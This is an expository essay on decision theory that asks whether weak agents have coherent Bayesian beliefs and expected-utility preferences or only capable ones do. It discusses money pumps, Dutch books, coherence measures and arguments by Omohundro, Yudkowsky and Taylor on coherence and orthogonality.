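# Do Weak Agents Have Bayesian and Expected-Utility Preferences, or Do These Arise Only at High Capability?

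## What the question asks, and how closeness to the ideal is measured

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs, preferences and choices should fit together. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. The standard ideal is an agent with Bayesian beliefs and VNM preferences. Bayesian beliefs, named after Thomas Bayes, are degrees of belief that obey the axioms of probability and change by conditioning on evidence. VNM preferences are named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave axioms for them in 1944. An agent with these preferences can be described as always choosing the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. An agent with both Bayesian beliefs and VNM preferences is coherent, and agents that fall short can be more or less incoherent.

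Probably no real agent meets the ideal exactly, so the question is how the shortfall varies with capability. Capability, which many writers call "intelligence", means how well an agent attains its ends across many tasks with the computation it has. Weak agents, which have little computation for the problems they face, might already be nearly coherent. Or coherence might arrive only as capability grows, or never have to arrive. The clearest recent statement of the second view is in Jessica Taylor's 2024 essay "The Obliqueness Thesis", which claims that agents of low intelligence will tend to have beliefs and values far from the Bayesian and VNM ideal, and agents of high intelligence will tend to be close to it. Taylor uses the claim to argue against the view that any level of intelligence combines equally easily with any final goal.

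Nobody can check a claim like that without knowing what the ideal requires and what counts as far from it.

### Preferences over lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked with lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and its prizes may themselves be lotteries, as Abram Demski explains in a wiki entry on their theorem. L ≽ M means that the agent likes L at least as much as M, L ≻ M that it strictly prefers L, and L ~ M that it is indifferent. The expression pL + (1−p)N denotes the lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. The examples in the table follow a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, destinations borrowed from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

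| Axiom | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both) | She can rank Bangkok against a coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam, or else finds them equally good. |
| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N | Liking Cardiff over Bangkok and Bangkok over Amsterdam, she likes Cardiff over Amsterdam. |
| Continuity | If L ≽ M ≽ N, some p makes pL + (1−p)N ~ M | Some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, is exactly as good to her as Bangkok for certain. |
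| Independence | L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N, for any p above 0 | Liking Cardiff over Bangkok, she likes "heads Cardiff, tails stay home" over "heads Bangkok, tails stay home". |

As Elliott Thornley stresses in *There are no coherence theorems*, the theorem holds that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility for some utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome. A lottery's expected utility is p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome oᵢ.

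The traveller's utilities come from her preferences over lotteries. We can set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then u(Bangkok) must be 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, u(Bangkok) would be 4, but her preferences would be the same. Any two utility functions for the same VNM preferences are related by u′ = a·u + b with a positive, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are.

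Completeness and transitivity alone guarantee far less than this. For a finite set of options, they guarantee an ordinal utility function, whose numbers record only the order of preference. Averages of these numbers are meaningless, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. In it, two prizes have ordinal utilities of 2 and 4, and two others have 0 and 5. A coin flip between the first two averages 3, and one between the other two averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 preserves the order of the prizes but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the ranking of the coin flips. Fixing the distances between utilities requires preferences over lotteries that also satisfy continuity and independence.

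The theorem does not establish whether an agent that breaks an axiom must come to harm, though Thornley complains that people cite it as if it did. How demanding the completeness axiom is depends on what a preference is. Many economists identify preference with choice, so completeness is automatically satisfied, because an agent facing two options ends up with one of them. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, and judgments can have gaps. For example, it is not obvious that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

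### Degrees of belief

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in their lotteries as given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, they interpreted them as objective chances, though the formalism allows other interpretations. Outside games of chance, an agent has to supply its own probabilities, so the ideal also needs a Bayesian standard for beliefs.

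Under the probability axioms, no probability is negative, anything certain has probability 1, and P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both happen. So an agent that gives rain a probability of 0.6 has to give no rain 0.4. Conditioning is the rule for learning. After observing E, an agent should change its probability for H to P(H and E) / P(E), using its old probabilities. For example, if it gave 0.5 to a cloudy dawn and 0.3 to a cloudy dawn followed by rain, it should give rain 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 after seeing clouds at dawn.

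On the usual reading, the middle axiom requires an agent with Bayesian beliefs to be certain of every theorem of arithmetic, including those that nobody has proved, because theorems hold in every possible situation. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience, and it is the hardest part of the ideal for a weak agent to meet.

Leonard Savage combined probability and utility in a single theory in 1954. His axioms concern preferences over acts whose results depend on the state of the world, and from them he derived a probability for each state and a utility for each result. An agent can have coherent probabilities without orderly preferences, or the reverse. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that an agent could also have both and still fail to combine them when it acts.

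### Sure losses

The usual way to show that incoherence is a fault is to show that an incoherent agent loses money. For preferences, the standard example is a cycle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates with pizza in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. A customer prefers pineapple to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. Holding a slice of mushroom, the customer pays one cent to swap it for pineapple. The seller then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and the onion for mushroom, both for free, and the customer accepts each time. The customer now has the original slice and one cent less, and would lose a dollar by repeating the cycle a hundred times.

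This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. Only one trade has to involve a strict preference that the agent will pay to satisfy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the agent finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, so it trades A for B and then B for C at no charge. It then pays a small sum to trade C for A, which it strictly prefers.

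A similar test applies to beliefs. Suppose a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. Each probability is the price at which the forecaster will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A bettor can sell the forecaster a rain ticket for 0.60 and a no-rain ticket for 0.50, taking in 1.10 and paying out exactly 1 whatever the weather. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together lose money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of stated probabilities is open to a Dutch book exactly when no probability distribution could have produced them.

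### How far beliefs are from coherent

De Finetti's theorem gives a yes or no. A question about closeness needs a number, and the size of the best Dutch book is a natural one. The bettor in the rain example could sell a thousand pairs of tickets and make 100, so the gain has to be divided by the amount staked. Each ticket has a stake of 1. The bettor staked 2 in all and gained 0.10, which is 0.05 per unit staked. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, a study of how coherent AI systems' forecasts are, call this figure the arbitrage profit. In general it is the solution to

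max over stakes b, with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1, of the smallest value, across all possible outcomes, of Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the stated probability of event i and 1ᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A negative stake is a bet against the event. With stakes of −½ on rain and −½ on no rain, the sum comes to 0.05 in either weather, and no other stakes guarantee more.

The arbitrage profit also measures how far a forecast is from being coherent. The coherent forecast nearest to (0.6, 0.5) is (0.55, 0.45), so each probability has to move by 0.05, the same amount as the profit. Andrews and Sarkar show that, in general, the arbitrage profit is the smallest x for which the whole set of probabilities can be made coherent by moving each one by at most x.

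Some breaches of the probability rules are harder to see than two numbers that fail to add up to 1. One of the language models in the study assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return landing in a band just below zero, 0.3833 to a band just above zero, and 0.8167 to the two bands combined. The separate probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each band and sells a third of a ticket on the combination gains about 0.011 per unit staked, however the stock moves.

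The measure depends on which questions are asked. Any forecaster scores zero when asked about a single uncertain event, and adding questions can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, so a comparison between a weak agent and a strong one is fair only if both answer the same questions. The measure also covers only what an agent states, which may differ from what it believes. Finally, it applies to one moment at a time, so a forecaster whose forecasts are consistent with one another on Monday and again on Tuesday scores zero on both days, even if conditioning on Monday night's news would have led to quite different forecasts on Tuesday.

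Coherence is also different from accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, a belief that is absurd but perfectly coherent.

There are competing measures of closeness to the ideal. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (2024) uses loss functions, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A correction from 0.001 to 0.051 is the same size as one from 0.50 to 0.55 when measured by arbitrage profit, but many times larger when measured by the divergence, which seems right if the event is a plane crash.

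### How far choices are from coherent

For choices, economists have a measure based on purchases, which goes back to S. N. Afriat's work in the 1960s and 1970s. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she shows that she likes the one she bought at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, she shows that she likes the one she bought more, assuming she could have spent the difference on something she wanted.

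On Monday apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and a shopper with 10 to spend buys two apples and four loaves. On Tuesday apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1, and she spends another 10 on four apples and two loaves. On each day, the basket she bought on the other day would have cost only 8. Her choices therefore imply that she prefers each basket to the other, so no utility function on which more is better fits both purchases. She also wasted money, because buying each basket on the other day would have got her the same food for 16 instead of 20.

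Afriat's efficiency index measures how severe the contradiction is. A basket counts as rejected only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent, so fewer comparisons count as e falls. The index is the highest value of e below which no contradiction remains. Here the purchases contradict each other at e = 1. The rejected baskets cost 8 out of the 10 spent, so the contradiction disappears once e falls below 0.8, and the index is 0.8. A shopper with no contradictions scores 1.

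Andrews describes several flaws in the measure. A shopper can score 1 despite contradictory choices if a basket she rejected cost exactly as much as the one she chose. For example, she might buy five apples and five loaves when both cost 1. The next day loaves cost 2, and she buys four apples and six loaves for 16, although five of each would have cost only 15. Her choices conflict, because on the first day she could have bought four apples and six loaves for exactly the 10 she spent. But with e even slightly below 1, the first day's comparison no longer counts, so the index is 1. Drawing prices at random from a continuous range removes the problem, provided she always spends her whole budget, because exact ties then have probability zero. Indices that measure how much money a trader could extract from the shopper also avoid the problem, but they can jump when her purchases change only slightly.

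An agent can also score high on the efficiency index without being very capable. If the budgets a tester offers rarely cross, even random purchases will seldom conflict. A shopper who spends everything on apples, whatever the prices, scores a perfect 1 without thinking. Capability therefore has to be measured separately, because inferring it from the index would assume that more capable agents come closer to the ideal, which is the question being tested.

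A more serious limitation is that a perfect score on this kind of revealed-preference test does not show VNM preferences over lotteries. By Afriat's theorem, purchases without contradictions fit *some* utility function over baskets. But that function is ordinal, and the shopper faced no risk, so her purchases provide no evidence about continuity or independence.

Suppose a gambler can buy rain tickets and dry tickets, which each pay £3 if they win. At one table a rain ticket costs £2 and a dry ticket £1, and she spends £5 on two rain tickets and one dry. At another table the prices are swapped, and she spends £50 on ten rain tickets and twenty dry. These choices pass Afriat's test with an efficiency index of 1. The larger purchase would have cost £40 at the first table, where she had only £5, so her choice there doesn't show that she preferred the smaller one. Yet no single belief about the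 weather fits both purchases if an extra pound is never worth more to her when she is richer. Under that assumption, buying more rain tickets than dry at double the price makes sense only if she thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. Her purchase at the second table makes sense only if she thinks dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain.

Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a test in 2015 that detects this. It checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function, with that same assumption about extra money, can account for a series of such purchases. Andrews adds a graded version, which also runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 exactly when the choices pass. The gambler scores 0.5 because at each table her larger holding is twice her smaller one. The test handles only money payoffs, and by design it counts aversion to unknown odds as a failure, though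 some would consider that aversion prudent.

### Which outcomes count

All of these measures depend on deciding, before the test starts, which things count as the same. Monday's four loaves count as the same thing as Tuesday's, and the pizza customer's last slice counts as the slice they started with. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew attention to how much the results depend on this decision.

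Shah's construction shows that any agent can be described as maximizing utility. It assigns a utility of 1 to the action the agent would take after each possible history of the world, and 0 to every other action. The agent then gets the maximum utility at every step. Even a robot that only twitches qualifies, with a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches in that order. Preference cycles disappear in the same way, because "mushroom" and "mushroom, after a spell with pineapple and onion" become different outcomes. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the everyday example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. They end up where they began with less money, but the airline has not money-pumped them, because they wanted to spend some time in Paris.

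Shah was criticizing the inference from "this agent is highly intelligent" to "this agent pursues goals in the world", but the construction applies equally to weak agents. If outcomes can be whole histories, described in any amount of detail, then rocks, bacteria and chess champions all maximize some utility function perfectly, so closeness to the ideal can't vary with capability.

The reply is to fix the outcomes first. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, an essay from August 2024, gives an example in which an agent can move to any state at every step but always stays put, and only the state at some final time has value. If the agent starts in state X, it stays there, so its behaviour is optimal only if X is at least as good as every other state. The same holds for every starting state, so always staying put is optimal only under a trivial utility function that values all final states equally.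 This result no longer holds if the agent can also receive rewards along the way, because those rewards can be assigned to whatever it happens to do.

The essay's argument involves no trader or adversary, and it extends to agents that fall slightly short of optimal. If a policy comes within a small amount ε of the best achievable value, then wherever it chooses inconsistently between two final states, their values can differ only slightly, so the argument can address a question of degree. However, there is no uncertainty in this world, so the proof yields neither probabilities nor expected utility. The contradiction also shows up only across several starting points, because an agent observed once, staying in X, might simply prefer X.

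Choosing a resource as the measure works in much the same way. If only energy matters to a bacterium, and not its route, then swimming in a circle back to the same spot wastes energy, and a biologist can measure how much. But the choice of what matters is an assumption about the agent, and it can be wrong. If we judge a hiker only by where she ends up, walking the whole trail looks like a mistake when she could have taken the bus. A finding that an agent is incoherent is therefore always relative to outcomes that somebody has specified.

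Ronny Fernandez gives a different answer in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Fernandez grants that every object maximizes some utility function, and asks when it is a good idea to model something that way. It is a poor idea for the twitching robot, because its utility function just lists the twitches, and anyone who could write it down would already know everything it could predict. This is sensible, though it makes the answer depend partly on who is doing the modelling.

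Grace's own objection to Shah is that an agent can look coherent from outside without being coherent inside. Her example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it originally got for $5. An observer could explain this by supposing that the program wanted exactly that sequence of deals. But if the program is actually driven by a liking for memberships, better memberships and its owner's money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it is incoherent by its own standards.

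Her point assumes that an agent has something inside to inspect, but not all agents do. The VNM theorem concerns behaving *as if* one had a utility function, which an agent can do without computing with one. For example, a program that plays noughts and crosses by looking up the best reply in a table behaves as if it were maximizing its chance of not losing, yet it holds no probabilities and calculates no averages. Conversely, a program may store an explicit utility function but estimate each option's expected utility from a handful of random samples, and so rank the same two options differently at different times.

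## The case that coherence comes with capability

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Steve Omohundro gave an early argument that capable agents become coherent. His company was then trying to build AI systems that could examine and rewrite their own programs. He expected such a system to end up close to ideal coherence however it was first built, whether as a neural network, a theorem prover or a product of simulated evolution.

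Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with axioms. A machine with a complicated origin may satisfy none of them, so Omohundro looked at what an agent loses by violating them. He defines a vulnerability as something that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own perspective. The basic resources are space, time, matter and usable energy. For example, someone whose preferences among three cities form a cycle will drive in a loop and end up where they started with less petrol. More resources help with nearly any goal, so a system that finds such a cycle in its own preferences has a reason to remove it. Omohundro then cites a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities must maximize expected utility. This claim goes beyond the VNM theorem, so it needs its own arguments.

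Animals get rid of vulnerabilities more slowly. Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and attacked it for hours, returning every day for a month. If birds had evolved around such bumpers, males that ignored them would have left more offspring, but natural selection works only on situations that actually occur. The bird's mistake looks more like a false belief than incoherent preferences, since attacking a rival every day makes sense if there is one. The contrast with self-improving systems doesn't depend on this example, though. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009) points out that in markets too, competitors put pressure only on the weaknesses they are currently exploiting. A system that can study itself could look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, and would have an incentive to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms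 of resources".

In this argument, coherence depends on an agent's ability to find and repair its own faults, which is narrower than capability. The argument does not apply to a very capable system that cannot change itself.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) expects self-improving systems to write down their goals as explicit utility functions. In a talk that same month, he argued that this change takes few resources and rules out every preference cycle at once, because numbers cannot form a cycle. He also defended completeness, on the grounds that a system may have to choose between any two outcomes. This defence equates preferring an outcome with choosing it. Storing a utility function may take few resources, but working out which action has the highest expected utility usually takes a lot of computation. Omohundro called doing this with limited computation "the central practical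 question".

Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh doubt that the system would want to become an expected-utility maximizer. In *AI prediction case study 5*, they argue that an agent that is exploitable in theory may lose very little in practice. People buy extended warranties, but they rarely lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick. An expected-utility maximizer would find even small avoidable losses intolerable, but an agent that isn't one yet has no reason to feel the same way. It might also consider the change dangerous. A maximizer sacrifices whatever its utility function leaves out, so an agent that wrote its function down badly could permanently lose things it cares about. This objection is strongest for an agent that understands itself poorly, so it counts least against Omohundro's claim about the most capable systems.

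Pressure towards coherence can also come from an agent's designers. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, gives the example of Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Each interception uses two $50,000 missiles, often against a rocket that cost a few hundred dollars and may land in an empty field. The control system has to weigh the expected harm against the expected cost, and inconsistent weighing would waste missiles or lives. This gives the designers a strong motive to make the system consistent, even if it can't modify itself.

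### Losses that people can see

Yudkowsky developed the argument further in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a website for explanations of technical ideas. Optimization here means any process that makes an agent do better by some standard, such as training, reprogramming or self-modification. The argument has three main premises. The first is that incoherence shows up in behaviour as a visible loss. The second is that strong and general optimization removes losses that are easy to detect. The third is that any mistake people can predict is easy enough to detect that the optimization will already have removed it. It follows that people should be unable to predict any specific incoherence in a highly optimized agent.

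For the first premise, the essay uses a version of Omohundro's loop in which the traveller pays $50 for each of three taxi rides and ends up back in the same city, $150 poorer. An agent can also lose without going in circles. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who cares only about how many lives he saves. A liver transplant for $1 million would save one life, and a dialysis machine for $100,000 would save three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved two more lives and kept $900,000. Once he has made every such improvement, his choices fit a single price per life, even if he never thinks of one. He might, for example, accept every project that costs less than $500,000 per life, unless it is too large for his remaining budget, and reject every project that costs more.

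Robert's case connects coherence to capability more directly than the taxi rides do. His prices become consistent as a by-product of getting better at saving lives, even though no trader is exploiting him and he has no interest in consistency. The example assumes he has one fixed goal, but the reasoning extends to several. If he values a child's life more than a pensioner's, but the ratio changes from one decision to the next, he could save more people of one age group without saving fewer of the other.

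### The switch example

The Arbital essay uses a simplified form of the Allais paradox as its example for choices under risk. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Each preference seems reasonable, but no utility function fits both. If we set u($0) = 0 and u($1 million) = 1, the first preference requires 0.9 × u($5 million) to be less than 1, so u($5 million) must be below 10/9. The second requires 0.09 × u($5 million) to be more than 0.1, so u($5 million) must be above 10/9.

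Experimenters give the two choices to separate groups, so they don't see any one person make both. But if they assign people to the groups at random, and 60% of one group take the sure million while 70% of the other take the 9% chance, then at least about 30% of people must have both preferences.

To show how the inconsistency can lead to a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a two-setting switch and a pair of ten-sided dice that together give a number from 00 to 99.

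| Roll | Switch at A | Switch at B |
|---|---|---|
| 00–89 | nothing | nothing |
| 90 | $1 million | nothing |
| 91–99 | $1 million | $5 million |

The switch starts at A, which gives a 10% chance of $1 million. The agent prefers a 9% chance of $5 million, so it pays a cent to move the switch to B. Then the first die, which gives the tens digit, comes up 9. A now gives $1 million for certain, and B gives a 90% chance of $5 million. The agent prefers the certain $1 million, so it pays another cent to move the switch back to A.

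The agent would have done better to leave the switch alone, whatever the dice showed. If the first die shows anything but 9, the agent wins nothing under either setting and has wasted one cent. If it shows 9, the agent has wasted two. The agent has broken the independence axiom, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with the same 90% chance of nothing mixed into both. An agent that planned ahead could avoid the loss without changing its preferences, so the example shows only that this kind of incoherence can cost money.

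### What optimization removes

The second premise requires only that somebody or something treats each loss as a separate problem, with or without knowing the theory. An agent that has lost $150 on taxis may notice that it wasted money, and programmers who see their system doing this will want to stop it. Arbital's essay describes this as a path from weak, incoherent agents to highly capable, coherent ones as more optimization acts on them. The essay assumes that the weak agents are incoherent.

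The essay's conclusion, as the word "appear" in its title suggests, is limited to what people can foresee. A strong chess program can often predict a grandmaster's next mistake when a novice cannot. Similarly, an agent might look perfectly coherent to every human while a large arbitrage profit is still available against it on questions too hard for humans to check. The premises support the claim that an agent's incoherence becomes hard to find for anyone with much less computing power than the agent and the process that optimized it, but they don't limit how much incoherence remains.

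Some later restatements drop this qualification. Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, draws from Omohundro and Yudkowsky the argument that very advanced AI should behave as if maximizing expected utility, because a series of trades could lead any other agent into a sure loss. In the version that Thornley attacks in *There are no coherence theorems*, advanced agents likewise avoid all dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy beats it in some respect the agent cares about and matches it in all others. An objection to these stronger versions may not refute Yudkowsky's weaker one.

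### Yudkowsky's exceptions

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence takes more computation than any limited agent has. His example is a program that judges whether a mathematical statement A is true. A smaller result, lemma B, would make A much easier to prove, but the program hasn't considered it. Suppose the program gives A a probability of 0.3. Somebody then asks how likely it is that A and B are both true. The question leads the program to consider B, which makes A seem more plausible, so it answers 0.5. But two statements together can't be more probable than one of them alone, and the program has learned nothing new about the outside world. A bettor who predicted this could buy a ticket on A for 0.30, later sell the program a ticket on A and B together for 0.50, and keep at least 0.20 whether or not the statements are true.

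The Arbital essay considers two ways to save the thesis from examples like this. The first is that highly optimized agents might strictly obey some limited version of Bayesian rationality, which would include a theory of logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from things already known). Yudkowsky finds this plausible but has no such version. The second is the claim that people will not be able to foresee any *large* violation, because a violation big enough to matter and simple enough to foresee would be worth removing. He recommends relying on the second claim in practice.

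Yudkowsky also gives an account, quoted in *Agency and Coherence*, of how a limited mind could come near an ideal that it can't compute. Someone doing a long piece of arithmetic can't check each line against all the numbers, but if each step is valid, the result is true of the numbers. Training can work on an agent in a similarly piecemeal way. For example, it might stop the agent from trading five apples for something on Monday, trading that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trading the oranges for four apples. With enough of these local corrections, the whole agent becomes an imperfect approximation to a utility maximizer.

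The comparison with arithmetic is limited because valid arithmetic steps guarantee a true result, while preferences that are acceptable individually can still form a cycle together, as the pizza customer's did. Training would have to correct the combination, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of options.

Removing incoherence can also do more harm than good. A comment on *Agency and Coherence* compares two agents. One never makes an incoherent step and takes one unit of time per step. The other makes an incoherent step 1% of the time but takes only 0.99 units per step. If a single incoherent step loses the race between them, the faster agent wins whenever it completes all *n* steps without one, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability is more than half for tasks of up to 68 steps, and on longer tasks the careful agent is more likely to win. If more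 capable agents take on longer tasks, the comparison gives some support to the view that coherence becomes more useful as capability rises. It also suggests that a little incoherence may be best for an agent whose tasks are short.

Some incoherence might do no damage, and then removing it would not be worth even a tiny amount of computation. The Arbital essay allows that people might be able to predict such incoherence in a very advanced agent, provided nobody could use it to make the agent worse off by its own preferences.

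Yudkowsky and Bagiński, in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, give two reasons to expect that a powerful agent will have gone through strong and general optimization: the practical ways of building one tend to involve it, and an agent that is already powerful will tend to optimize itself. The most important exception would be a system that people made powerful by running known algorithms with huge amounts of computing power, and then somehow prevented from modifying itself or building other agents, because neither reason would apply to it. Yudkowsky has put the probability that powerful agents will be highly optimized at only 75%.

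He also admits that some unknown theory might be better than probability and expected utility, in which case the most capable agents would follow that theory. The Arbital essay therefore advises against any plan for safe AI that would fail catastrophically if advanced agents turned out not to be coherent.

### Taylor's Argument from Bayes/VNM

Yudkowsky takes the incoherence of weak agents for granted, but Taylor argues for it in "The Obliqueness Thesis". The essay argues against the orthogonality thesis, which in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky also has a strong form, which holds that building an intelligent agent to pursue a given goal adds no difficulty beyond that of computing how to achieve the goal. On this view, an agent devoted to making paperclips is no harder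 to build than an equally intelligent one devoted to something nobler, if the two goals are equally hard to compute.

Taylor calls the main argument against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis the "Argument from Bayes/VNM". In complex environments, exact Bayesian reasoning and exact maximization of expected utility need more computation than anyone could supply, so AI researchers use approximate methods. Taylor concludes that an agent of low intelligence will tend to be far from having Bayesian beliefs and VNM preferences. Money pumps, meanwhile, push extremely intelligent agents towards coherence. Low intelligence therefore combines awkwardly with coherent values, and high intelligence with incoherent ones, which contradicts the strong thesis. Taylor thinks the argument also casts doubt on Bostrom's version, because incoherent values would limit how intelligent an agent could be.

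Calculating the best action exactly is intractable for strong agents as well as weak ones. Omohundro shows that the number of computational steps in a straightforward calculation grows in proportion to N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ, where S is the number of possible observations, A the number of possible actions and N the number of time steps. For ten observations, ten actions and ten time steps, that is about 10²¹. Each further time step multiplies this number by roughly a hundred, so a computer a million times faster could look only about three time steps further ahead. To get close to the ideal, a strong agent therefore needs good approximations and a way to find and correct the worst errors.

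An agent that cannot compute the ideal exactly may still come close to it, just as 3.14 is close enough to pi for most purposes. To show that weak agents are *far* from coherent, Taylor also needs to show that the approximations they can compute are badly incoherent. Taylor anticipates the objection that a weak agent could have coherent probabilities for the facts it cannot compute.

Taylor's argument therefore contains two claims, and either could be false independently of the other. If weak agents can be nearly coherent, money pumps might still force strong agents to be coherent, but coherence would then change little with capability. If money pumps put less pressure on agents than Taylor claims, weak and strong agents alike might be badly incoherent. The conclusion that agents go from incoherent to coherent as they grow more capable needs both claims, though either one alone would still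 rule out one combination of intelligence and values.

Defenders of orthogonality can accept both claims and reply that coherence doesn't favour any particular goal, since the axioms allow an agent to want either paperclips or staples. Taylor agrees that the axioms don't determine the utility function, and therefore rejects the opposite extreme, that all goals converge as intelligence grows. Taylor's position, "obliqueness", is that growing intelligence changes an agent's values without making all agents' values the same.

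The pizza customer shows how becoming coherent could have this effect. Reversing any one of the customer's three preferences breaks the cycle and leaves a consistent order, so there are three equally small repairs, each with a different favourite topping. Coherence requires the customer to give up at least one of these preferences but doesn't determine which. This supports Taylor against the view that an agent could always become more intelligent without changing any of its values. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's version, which is only about which combinations of intelligence and values are possible.

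### Why beliefs and values come together

The orthogonality thesis is about goals, but Taylor's argument is also about beliefs. One reason to treat them together is that a loss often depends on both. The rain forecaster's sure loss, for example, came from weighting the possible winnings by probabilities that added up to more than 1, though there was nothing wrong with wanting the money.

Taylor's own reason is that an agent's behaviour may not reveal where its beliefs end and its values begin. Suppose an agent chooses the action *a* that maximizes

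Σ P(w) U(r(a, w)),

where the sum runs over possible worlds *w*, P(w) is the probability of each world, r(a, w) is the outcome of the action in that world, and U is the agent's utility function. Now pick any fact *e* about the world. Double the weight of every world in which *e* is true, and rescale the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. Then halve the utility of every outcome in those worlds. The doubling and the halving cancel out, and the rescaling multiplies the value of every action by the same positive number. The new agent has different beliefs and different values, but it always acts as the old one did.

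For example, a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella gives rain a probability of 0.25. Being dry but carrying an umbrella has a utility of 6, being dry with free hands 10, and being soaked 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 6, and leaving it has 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, so the walker leaves it. A second walker gives rain a probability of 0.4, and their utilities are the same as the first walker's if it stays dry but half as large if it rains. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.8, and leaving it has 0.6 × 10 = 6. Both values are 0.8 times the first walker's, so the second walker also leaves the umbrella.

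But the second walker gives being dry with an umbrella a utility of 3 in the rain and 6 in fine weather. This is possible only if the outcome includes the weather. Otherwise, being dry with an umbrella is the same outcome in both cases and can have only one utility. Taylor's formula has the same restriction. It defines the new utility function on outcomes but divides by a quantity that depends on the world, so the outcome must include whether *e* is true.

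Without that record, a simple test can tell beliefs and values apart if a prize is worth the same in any weather. Each walker chooses between a prize if it rains and a lottery with a 30% chance of the same prize. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.25 will take the lottery, and someone who gives it 0.4 will bet on rain. The test fails to distinguish the two walkers here only because the second values a prize half as much in the rain. For them, the bet on rain is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of a fine-weather prize and the lottery is worth 0.3 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.24, so they take the lottery, as the first walker does.

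Taylor uses this duality for a second argument against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. Few people would claim that an agent's beliefs are independent of its intelligence, and if beliefs and values are interchangeable, it is hard to see why its values would be independent either. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the Argument from Bayes/VNM, because someone could reply that beliefs also have a fixed part, such as an agent's initial probabilities, and that only this part is interchangeable with values. The proof also applies only to agents that already maximize expected utility. Taylor suggests that the duality extends to agents with limited computation, but the essay also says that weak agents are far from maximizing expected utility, so the extension to them remains a conjecture.

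## The case that weak agents can be Bayesian about what they cannot compute

In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Leonard Savage raised a problem for his own theory. Suppose someone has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, they would have to calculate the digit even if the calculation cost more than they could win, which Savage thought wasteful. He wanted the theory to allow for the effort of thinking, but he suspected, though he could not prove it, that this would lead to paradox.

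In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) trace the problem to logical omniscience. Rain falls in some possible states of the world and not in others, so an agent can give it any probability from 0 to 1. But the sixth decimal of pi is 2 in every state, so an agent that gives that a probability below 1 is open to a Dutch book.

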